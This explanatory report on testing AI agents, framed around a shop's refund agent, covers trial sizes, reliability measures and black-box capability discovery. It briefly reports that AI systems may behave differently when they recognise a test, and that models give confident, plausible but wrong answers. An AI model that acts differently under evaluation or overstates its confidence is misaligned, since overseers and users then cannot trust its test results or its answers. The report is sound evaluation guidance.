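The owner tries both agents on one delivery question and one disputed claim. A fails on the claim, so the owner gives it only the delivery questions, and it answers all 60 correctly. B passes both tests. A disputed claim seems harder than a partial refund, so the owner assumes B can handle partial refunds too and gives it the whole inbox. B gets 70 emails right and 30 wrong. If a correct reply saves the owner $2 of work and a wrong refund costs $38, A saves $120 a week and B loses $1,000.

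The result depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong refund cost less than about 67 cents, B would be the better choice even with the owner's false belief, because its ten extra successes would outweigh its 30 failures. B's weakness does harm only because the owner's test didn't reveal it. If the owner knew about it, they would keep partial refunds away from B and save $140, more than A could save no matter how little a wrong refund cost.

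Vafa and colleagues build the cost of a mistake into their measure with a number α, which states how many times worse a wrong answer is than a right answer is good. Handing over a task then pays on average when b − α(1 − b) is at least zero, that is, when

b ≥ α / (1 + α)

At the shop's prices, α is 38/2, or 19, so the owner should delegate a type of email only when at least 95% sure that the agent will get it right. A person who weighs mistakes and successes equally needs to be only 50% sure.

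The researchers then scored eight models by how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' actual answers. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest, with 0.569 out of 1, and Alpaca, a small early model, scored lowest, with 0.466. At the 99% threshold they swapped places, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379. People who had seen a large model give a good answer were too ready to expect more good answers from it. For example, respondents who saw Llama-2 70B correctly track which positions some footballers held after a series of swaps expected it to solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

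However, the reversal at 99% is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions for each model. The trained language model also took the place of people at this stage, on the assumption that they had seen only one answer. A user who has watched a system for a month has far more evidence. All eight models are now old, so their ranking doesn't matter to a buyer today. The arithmetic of agents A and B doesn't depend on the ranking, and it applies whenever a system is weak where its user expects it to be strong.

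### Why success on hard tasks does not guarantee success on easy ones

The owner's mistake was to assume that agent B could do an easier task because it had done a harder one. This assumption is usually sound for people. For example, an accountant who can prepare a company's tax return can add up a column of figures. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it holds for language models.

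One study tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM), on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers estimated how many people out of 100 would fail each question, and they put each question to the models in 15 natural wordings. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. A response was avoidant if the model declined or otherwise failed to answer.

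Models got worse as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty was some guide. But in almost every subject, the models made mistakes even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions.

The bigger and more polished models also declined to answer much less often, and many of the answers they gave instead were plausible but wrong. Users lost a warning they had relied on. The earliest models failed at sums such as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which gave people reason to trust them with arithmetic, but they could still fail when someone typed "Add 3913 and 92".

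Checking did not make up for this. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. The participants often marked wrong answers as correct, including on questions they could recognise as hard. Both the models' errors and the participants' oversights were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can verify an answer quickly. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, so the owner should do better with refunds than they did with chemistry. Even so, some replies will take the owner much longer to check than others, since comparing a refund with the price on an order takes seconds, but establishing that a customer was promised a discount by phone takes longer.

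The models in that study are several generations old, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use tools or reason at length before answering, which most leading systems now do. In a companion document, they collected dozens of similar failures from the next generation, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they hand-picked those examples, the collection can't show how common the failures were. Today's best models make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, but they still make some, as the results of *Humanity's First Exam* show.

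In that test, models did better where people did worse. This seems to contradict the finding that models make more errors on what people find harder, but both results can be true because Zhou and colleagues mostly compared harder and easier examples of the same task, while the later test compared different types of task. So the owner can reasonably expect a partial refund on a nine-item order to be riskier than one on a two-item order. It is much less safe to assume that a system that handles disputed claims well will also handle partial refunds well, or that one that handles partial refunds well can read a photograph of a receipt.

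### The jagged frontier

Business writers often call this irregular capability boundary a "jagged frontier", a phrase from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) was formally published in March 2026, but the experiment tested GPT-4 when generative AI had been public for less than a year (Harvard, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

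Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that GPT-4 helped consultants invent a product and plan its launch. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. The other assignment was a business case that required combining figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

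The researchers designed the business case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how often AI makes professionals worse at their work, and a current model might solve the case easily. But the consultants were qualified, and many who used GPT-4 got the wrong answer, while most of their colleagues solved the case without it. A shop owner who reads the agent's recommendation before deciding on a claim could likewise do worse than one who reads only the customer's email.

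Newer models are much more capable, but strong test results still don't guarantee good everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily business of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its own index of AI capabilities.

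### Misjudging how much a system has helped

After a few weeks with the agent, the owner may still badly misjudge how much time it saves, even on work they know thoroughly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest evidence of this, from a trial by METR, the group behind the time horizons.

Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real jobs that needed doing on software they had worked on for five years on average. For each job, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI. Because they had defined the jobs before the toss, AI could not change which jobs they chose or make them look more productive by splitting one job into several. Becker and colleagues then estimated

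S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers predicted an S of −24% beforehand. Afterwards they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%. A job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the programmers thought it had taken about 48.

Their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they were wrong about what AI contributed. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some found the work less tiring with AI, and easier work may feel quicker.

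The slowdown itself no longer applies to current tools. The programmers used models from early 2025, and they knew their large, demanding projects well, which left less for AI to add. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reports the results. For ten of the original programmers, the estimate of S was now −18%, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%. For 47 new programmers, it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

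METR nevertheless thinks that AI probably did speed the programmers up, and by more than these figures suggest. Between 30% and 50% of them held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. Other programmers refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. The trial therefore left out many of the jobs on which AI would have saved the most time.

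A newer study design avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had the same task, speeding up a program, and each was randomly assigned a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The study was a pilot and didn't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI, but a business choosing between two agents could run a similar comparison.

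It is still unclear how much people overestimate today's systems. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answer for how much more *valuable* their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing them even though they matter little, such as building an interactive chart when a plain table would do. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

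People may also notice the time they save but miss the problems and extra work that come later or fall on someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted, while code review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster. The review isn't fully reliable, since it calls the original programmers' result in METR's second trial essentially unchanged when the estimate had moved from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a similar gap. Developers with AI write much more code but don't release correspondingly more software. In the shop, the owner would see at once that the inbox was empty by ten o'clock. The second email from a customer who got the wrong amount would arrive days later, and the owner could easily mistake it for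 new work.

### What informal trials catch

In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their work and style. They also mentioned clarity, trust, stability and the handling of vague requests, and these were largely the qualities they looked for in their own tests. A feeling doesn't prove that a benchmark is wrong, and the programmers in METR's trial had strong feelings too. But they were estimating how long the same job would have taken without AI, which they couldn't observe, while a tester who finds a reply cold or confusing is judging the reply itself.

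That kind of judgement matters a great deal for the refund agent, because a reply can apply the policy correctly and still lose a customer by opening with three paragraphs of terms and conditions. The owner would notice this in the first few replies but could not learn it from any published score. Old emails from the shop's inbox are also messier than benchmark tasks tend to be, and because they are private, they are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

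Informal trials are also better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out. If the agent gets a partial refund wrong in a test, the owner knows it can make that mistake and can handle partial refunds without it until there is good reason to trust it with them. People seem to sense this difference. The model that Vafa and colleagues trained on their survey predicted an average chance of 46% that someone would revise a belief after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. An owner will therefore learn more by testing the emails most likely to cause mistakes than by looking for impressive replies.

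## Designing trials that support a conclusion

The shop owner needs a planned trial before letting the refund agent issue refunds unsupervised, because informal testing can't show that the agent makes few enough mistakes. In a planned trial, the owner chooses the cases by a stated rule and sets the pass mark in advance.

The owner will have to design the trial, because no off-the-shelf test covers this shop's policy and order records. In August 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft method for testing AI systems. Its announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), says that requirements and evaluation methods can vary widely between applications. According to a notice from the American National Standards Institute, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their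 own tests from their own objectives.

### What counts as a failure, and how many are tolerable

The owner starts by writing down the task family, which is the set of all tasks the trial's conclusion should cover. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines every capability relative to such a family, so a claim like "it can handle refunds" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the family. The owner might write "refund requests by email, in English, for orders under $200 from the past twelve months". The trial would then not support a conclusion about a request in Polish or a $900 order.

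The tester next defines what counts as a failure. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI framework for deciding whether an agent is fit for a particular job, separates what the tester measures on each run from the rule that turns those measurements into a pass or a fail. The rule is fixed in advance and can cover procedure as well as the result. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline agent changes the right customer's booking but skips the identity check, a shortcut an impostor could use. The shop owner might likewise fail any refund the agent makes without checking whether it has already refunded the order, even if the amount is right.

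The tolerable failure rate follows from the money at stake. Suppose the shop makes 400 refunds a month, an error loses $40 on average, and the owner can put up with losing $80 a month. Then

tolerable errors = 80 / 40 = 2 a month

tolerable failure rate = 2 / 400 = 0.5%

A jeweller who loses $400 per error, with the same number of refunds and the same budget for losses, could tolerate an error rate of only 0.05%. This limit applies when nobody checks the refunds before the money is sent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable on its own.

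### How many trials it takes

If an agent fails on a proportion p of refunds, it gets n independent refunds in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that is right 90% of the time will pass ten trials in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the same agent handled 400 refunds a month, it would make about 40 errors and lose $1,600 each month.

To find out which failure rates a clean trial rules out, the owner can look for the rate at which a clean trial would be a 5% fluke:

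(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent with a failure rate higher than p would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the trials without a failure. Statisticians call p the upper limit at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small medical studies in which no patient suffers the side effect the doctors are worried about.

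The "rule of three" estimates p as 3/n, which is easy to work out mentally. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for more than 30 cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Surgeons were then taking up keyhole operations and reporting series with no deaths, and the paper reminded them that a complication's absence from a series doesn't mean it will never happen.

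| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Rule of three | Errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 104 |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 56 |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 12 |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | 4 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2 |

The owner needs 598 trials without a failure to support the 0.5% limit. That is about a month and a half of the shop's refunds, and checking them at a minute each would take ten hours. The jeweller would need 5,990. Halving the tolerable failure rate roughly doubles the number of trials needed, so some targets are too low to test in practice. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error.

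Small trials can still rule out a very bad system. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If doctors also give seven patients a treatment meant to protect their hearing, and none of them loses any, the doctors can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson accept lower confidence in pilot studies because a larger study will follow. An owner who plans to keep checking refunds could also accept lower confidence at first. Showing that the system meets the 0.5% limit takes 460 clean trials at 90% confidence and 277 at 75%.

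A test that allows no errors can reject a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, five times better than the shop needs, has only a 55% chance of completing 598 trials without an error. The owner can allow one failure by running 947 trials instead, but should choose between the two plans before starting. Extending the 598-trial plan after a failure gives an unfit agent a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

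The upper limit is also a poor forecast. After ten clean trials it is 26%, which would mean losses of more than $4,000 a month, but few owners would expect to lose that much. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% limits to be cautious can backfire when the figures go into further decisions. They recommend starting from what one already knows about the likely rate and updating that with the results. However, even supposedly neutral starting points give different estimates. If the owner treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after ten clean trials is 8.3%, while another common neutral choice gives 4.5%. The upper limit doesn't require choosing a starting point, and it suits the question of whether an agent has shown enough to work alone.

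There is a cheaper way to stay within the $80, which is to give the agent fewer refunds. Chatrath and colleagues measure the reliability of the person and the agent together:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases the agent settles alone, a is its success rate on them, and h is the success rate on the cases a person reviews. If the shop owner reviews the trickiest 40% of refunds and makes no mistakes, the agent settles the other 240 a month. It can fail on 0.83% of these and still make only two errors a month. To support that limit, the owner needs 358 trials without an error, all on refunds of the kind the agent will settle alone.

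An agent's average score doesn't show how much work it will leave for people. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Answers in which a system had little confidence went to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the questions and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% reviewed. These shares depend on how often the clinicians are assumed to be right. An owner who wants to rely on h should occasionally check the reviewed refunds too.

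### Running the trial so that the figure holds

The formula assumes that each trial is a random draw from the work the agent will actually do. If the owner picks 598 emails that look interesting, or takes them all from a quiet February, the 0.5% limit applies only to emails like those. It is better to number a full year's refund requests and have a computer choose 598 at random. AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the emails should reach the agent in the same form as real ones.

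The trials also have to be independent. Chatrath and colleagues do not count repeated runs of one task as new cases. Sixty emails run ten times each make 600 runs but only sixty cases, and sixty cases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.9%. An agent's errors tend to cluster on particular inputs, as Kelly and colleagues found with easy questions, so repeated runs of an email the agent can handle reveal very little. Chatrath and colleagues also warn about cases that share a customer, an account or a site. For example, forty complaints about the same delayed lorry are closer to one case than to forty.

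Trials reveal failures only if someone notices them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical research, recommends asking of any report of "no adverse effects" how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the owner's check catches only four errors in five, 598 apparently clean trials support a limit of about 0.6% instead of 0.5%. Some errors come to light only when a customer complains later, and a customer who receives too much may never mention it.

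The owner's answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. The agents were much more accurate on those 26 tasks, and their confidence matched their results better, because some of their confident, correct answers had been marked wrong in the full set. A shop's past refund decisions probably contain mistakes too. When the agent disagrees with an old decision, the owner should check both against the policy before recording a failure.

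Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the trial. Chatrath and colleagues split their cases into two groups, adjust the arrangement using the first, freeze it, and test it once on the second. If the owner rewrites the agent's instructions after a failure and runs the same 598 emails again, a clean result shows only that the new instructions suit those emails. After any such change, the owner needs fresh cases. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change made after the agent is deployed and retesting the parts it affects.

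### What to vary

A random sample shows how often the agent fails in ordinary use. To find out what makes it fail, the owner has to change the conditions on purpose and keep those results separate from the 598.

The simplest variation is to run the same email several times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of programming agents built from three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted for each task. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model chooses its words least randomly. They recommend running each task several times and working out in advance how many runs it takes to detect a difference of the size one cares about.

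Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. The owner can find a consistent weakness like Doubao's with one run and keep such cases away from the agent. Finding an intermittent weakness takes repeated runs, because an agent that gets an email wrong half the time has a 50% chance of passing one run but only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

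The next test is whether the agent handles rewording consistently. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five versions of each task the way people type, with typos, missing capitals, abbreviations and second thoughts, while keeping all the information. For example, a neatly written question about the population of a capital city became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The owner could do the same with twenty typical refund requests and check that the agent reaches the same decision on every version of a request.

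Tools can also fail, and the same study simulated this by giving each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. The most common faults were timeouts (30% of faults), server errors (25%), messages that the agent had sent too many requests (20%) and broken connections (15%). The rest were incomplete, garbled or empty replies. The study's published code makes the test much easier by retrying a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls end in a lasting fault.

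The code also reports such a fault without making the call, so it misses a serious risk for a shop. A refund can go through even though its confirmation is lost, and an agent that sees only a timeout may then issue the refund again. The owner should test this case on a copy of the payment system and check for a second refund.

Rabanser and colleagues also changed the form of the data without changing its meaning, by renaming fields, rearranging replies and writing dates and times differently. For a shop with a 30-day returns window, dates are worth a separate trial, because 03/04 could mean 3 April or 4 March.

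Rare but expensive cases need a separate batch because a random sample will contain few of them. Suppose one email in 200 asks for the refund to go to a different card, which may be a sign of fraud. A sample of 598 would contain about three. If the agent handled all three correctly, its failure rate on such emails could still be as high as 63%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes how researchers apply the rule of three to separate groups of patients for the same reason. The owner could collect or write sixty such emails. If the agent made no mistakes on them, the upper limit on its failure rate would fall to about 5%.

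When some failures are worse than others, Chatrath and colleagues let a tester set a separate condition, such as a maximum probability of one named severe event. They also mention conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Either would distinguish an agent that overpays by $5 twice a month from one that hands $200 to a thief just as often.

### Twelve measures of reliability

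The study by Rabanser and colleagues is the most complete attempt so far to turn such variations into a general profile of an agent. It groups twelve measures into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
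| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats and names, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy on reworded tasks, divided by normal accuracy |
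| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The researchers measure outcome consistency by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks, where p̂ is the success rate on each task. An agent that correctly approves a refund on all five runs scores 1 for that task, and so does one that wrongly refuses it on all five. An agent that approves it on three runs and refuses it on two scores 0.04. The measure therefore separates consistency from ability, but it needs to be read alongside accuracy. The robustness measures do too, because an agent that gets 40% right both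 before and after a change scores a perfect 1.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It equals 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve searching the web, reading files and combining the information found. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that most of the remaining variation would come from technical causes such as the load on the provider's servers.

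Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents that could do a task often did not succeed on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. The order can matter. If a shop's agent tells a customer the money is on its way before it tries to pay, it has made a false promise if the payment fails. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

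Most models coped well with faults and changed formats, although the result for faults is weaker than it looks because few of the simulated faults lasted. Rewording requests caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread request does less damage in customer service, where only a few actions are possible, than on the open web, where it can lead the agent to run a different search. That would be mildly good news for the shop owner, whose agent can only reply, refund or refer.

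Calibration has improved in newer models, especially Anthropic's, but every model was still overconfident on the customer-service tasks in τ-bench. The researchers also checked whether accuracy on these tasks rose when they kept only the answers in which an agent was most confident. It rose modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but for most other models the result looked no better than picking answers at random. An owner who plans to let the agent settle only the refunds for which it reports high confidence should therefore test that rule like any other part of the system.

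On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations for all models were incorrect charges and refunds, which the shop's trial is meant to detect.

These findings are more useful for comparing agents than for approving one. Running 26 tasks five times still tests only 26 cases, so even a perfect record could not rule out a failure rate as high as about 11%. The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have given a different profile. GPT-4o, an older model, judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

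Rabanser and colleagues don't use the classical definition of reliability, the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They explain that a general agent could meet any web page, tool or request, so there is no fixed set of demands over which to calculate a probability, and that people don't agree on what counts as a failure. A shop owner is in a better position because the past year's inbox gives a fair picture of the demands and the owner decides what counts as a failure.

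### What testing from outside cannot rule out

Wu and colleagues ask when a finite number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks if the tester sees only the system's answers. If the claim is about average performance on cases from one stable source, random sampling is enough. It works for any system, whatever its inner workings, because it relies only on how the tester draws the cases.

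The number of trials then grows with the inverse square of the error the tester will accept in the estimate, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. Estimating an unknown failure rate to within half a percentage point could take about 38,000 trials if the rate were near a half. The shop needs only 598 because it only needs to check whether a rate that should be tiny is below a limit.

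More trials are needed when the agent works in several unlike settings and the owner wants a figure for each. Wu and colleagues prove that m settings can require on the order of m/ε² trials. In their proof, each setting has one question, and a separate coin toss decides whether the system answers it correctly slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Results in one setting therefore give no information about another. However the tester divides the trials, at least one setting gets, on average, no more than an equal share, and that share has to be large enough to reveal a slight bias. Looking only for the worst setting takes no fewer trials, since any of them could be the worst. If the shop sold in five languages and the owner wanted the 0.5% limit to hold in each, the safe plan would be 598 trials per language, or 2,990 in all.

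Settings that overlap need far fewer trials, because the same trials can be used for each. Suppose that 80% of refund requests concern late parcels and 20% damaged goods for most of the year, and that these shares are reversed after Christmas. The owner can run one set of trials, half on each kind of request, and weight the results to match each period. For most of the year, a failure on a late parcel counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and one on damaged goods 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. After Christmas the weights swap. If 100 trials produce one failure on late parcels and four on damaged goods, the estimated failure rate is (1 × 1.6 + 4 × 0.4)/100 = 3.2% for most of the year and 6.8% after Christmas.

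Wu and colleagues show that this method needs a number of trials on the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε. V, which they call the χ²-radius, measures how far the settings differ from the best shared pool. To calculate it for one setting, the tester takes each kind of case, squares the amount by which its weight differs from 1, multiplies by its share of the pool and adds up the results. In the example, both seasons come to 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.36. The number of settings now enters only through a logarithm, so adding seasons with similar mixes costs little. Weighting can't help with a kind of email that is missing from the pool, though. It also requires the owner to know each season's mix, and Wu and colleagues assume throughout that the tester knows the task family completely.

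Wu and colleagues prove that tests of answers alone cannot in general establish that an agent is right on *every* case, or even count its errors to within a modest margin. Their proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails only on a short, unbroken block of inputs in a random place. Unless a test lands inside the block, the two give identical answers, so the tester has to report the same number of errors for both. If the block is longer than twice the permitted margin, that number must be off by more than the margin for at least one of them.

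For example, suppose a shop has a million orders and its agent mishandles fifty consecutive ones, perhaps because a software update stored that afternoon's prices in a different format. If the owner tests 5,000 orders chosen at random, the chance of including any of those fifty is at most 5,000 × 50 / 1,000,000, or 25%. The agent will therefore appear flawless at least three times out of four.

The faulty program in the proof needs only two comparisons, to check whether a number is at or above the start of the block and at or below its end. This simplicity weakens the objection that the program is contrived and that real systems don't have such well-hidden faults. A tester can ask more questions than the program has parts and still miss the fault. The results on averages still hold. Fifty bad orders in a million are a failure rate of 0.005%, far below what the shop can tolerate, and the 598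 trials were not designed to detect a rate that low.

The theorem concerns Boolean circuits, idealised programs that turn a string of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but haven't proved them. They also give an example where testing works. A parity function reports whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knew that a system had to be a parity function, a wrong one would pass ten random tests less than once in a thousand attempts. This guarantee depends on knowing how the system is built, and a shop owner has no comparable knowledge of a language model.

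If a mistake must never happen, the owner therefore needs a way to prevent it besides running more trials. Pan and colleagues recommend turning an agent's rules into permissions and separate checks that the agent cannot waive. For example, if the payment system refuses a second refund on any order number, the agent cannot issue a double refund, even on orders nobody tested.

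## Having a program question the system for the user

To find out what a successful refund depends on, the shop owner would have to vary the circumstances one at a time, such as whether the parcel has arrived, whether the customer paid with two cards, and whether somebody has already refunded the order. Verma, Srivastava and others at Arizona State University have written programs that do this for the user. Such a program chooses the situations, has the AI system act in them inside a simulator, and produces a capability model in words the user understands.

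### Asking where two descriptions disagree

In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) imagine a customer who wants a robot to fetch groceries but doubts that it can. The customer could ask a human courier whether refrigerated food can go in an ordinary bag, and in summer a "yes" would be worrying. A robot may have no way of describing what it does, so the researchers' program questions it through a simulator. Each question consists of a starting situation and a list of commands, and the answer is how many commands the robot completed and the situation when it stopped.

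The program needs the robot's list of commands, a simulator, and a vocabulary of yes-or-no facts that the user understands, such as "the package is in the truck". For each command, it has to find the preconditions (what must be true or false beforehand) and the effects (what the command changes). A fact may have to be true beforehand, may have to be false, or may not matter. Afterwards, the command may have made it true, made it false or left it alone. That makes nine combinations, but two are redundant, because a command can't make a fact true if it had to be true already, or false if it had to be false. Seven remain, so the number of possible descriptions is

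7^(commands × facts)

Two commands and five facts already give 7¹⁰, or about 280 million.

The researchers' Agent Interrogation Algorithm starts with an empty description and fills in one blank at a time, instead of checking every possible description. One blank might be whether loading a truck requires the package to be at the depot. The package might have to be there, have to be elsewhere, or its location might make no difference. The algorithm takes two of these candidates and uses planning software to search for a question on which they predict different results. It then uses the robot's behaviour to eliminate at least one candidate, along with every longer description that contains the same error.

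Suppose a candidate correctly states that loading puts the package in the truck, but omits that the package leaves the depot. According to this candidate, the robot can load the same package twice in a row. When the program gives the robot those two commands, the robot stops after the first, so the program can discard the candidate.

The researchers tested the algorithm on agents for ten standard planning problems, whose true descriptions they had hidden from it. The smallest problem, with three commands and five facts, has about 4.7 trillion possible descriptions, and the algorithm found the right one in 17 questions. The card game FreeCell needed the most questions, 535. For comparison, the researchers gave an older program, FAMA, recordings of randomly chosen behaviour. FAMA sometimes came close to the right description sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling with more recordings,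 so a user would not have known when to stop adding them.

Verma and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finishes and that the description it produces matches the agent's behaviour. Wu and colleagues' proof that outside tests can miss a rare fault still holds, because the algorithm assumes that a list of preconditions and effects, in the user's vocabulary, can describe the agent's behaviour exactly. An agent that mishandles fifty consecutive orders breaks this assumption unless the vocabulary includes a fact that identifies those orders. Verma and colleagues also warn that the description will reproduce any errors in the simulator's design.

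### Abilities that nobody listed

Describing each command doesn't help a user much when the commands are very small. A program that plays a game like *The Legend of Zelda* acts by pressing keys, and a user who knows what each key does still won't know whether the program can beat the monster Ganon. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) therefore distinguishes an agent's actions, such as keystrokes, from its capabilities, which also depend on how well it plans. A software update can change the capabilities without changing the keys.

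The program finds capabilities in recordings of the agent at work. It gives the agent random tasks and translates each moment of the recording into the user's vocabulary. Many keystrokes change nothing that the vocabulary can express. When a description does change, for example from "the monster is alive" to "the monster is not alive", the program records the change as a candidate capability. It then merges candidates that differ only in which objects are involved, so defeating the monster from one square counts as the same capability as defeating it from another.

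The program then completes the preconditions by the same method of elimination, but it gives the agent situations to reach instead of commands to follow. The agent can get from one situation to the next by any route, and the program records only whether it gets there. According to the finished description of the fight, if the player is next to a living monster, the player can reach a state in which the monster is defeated and its square is empty.

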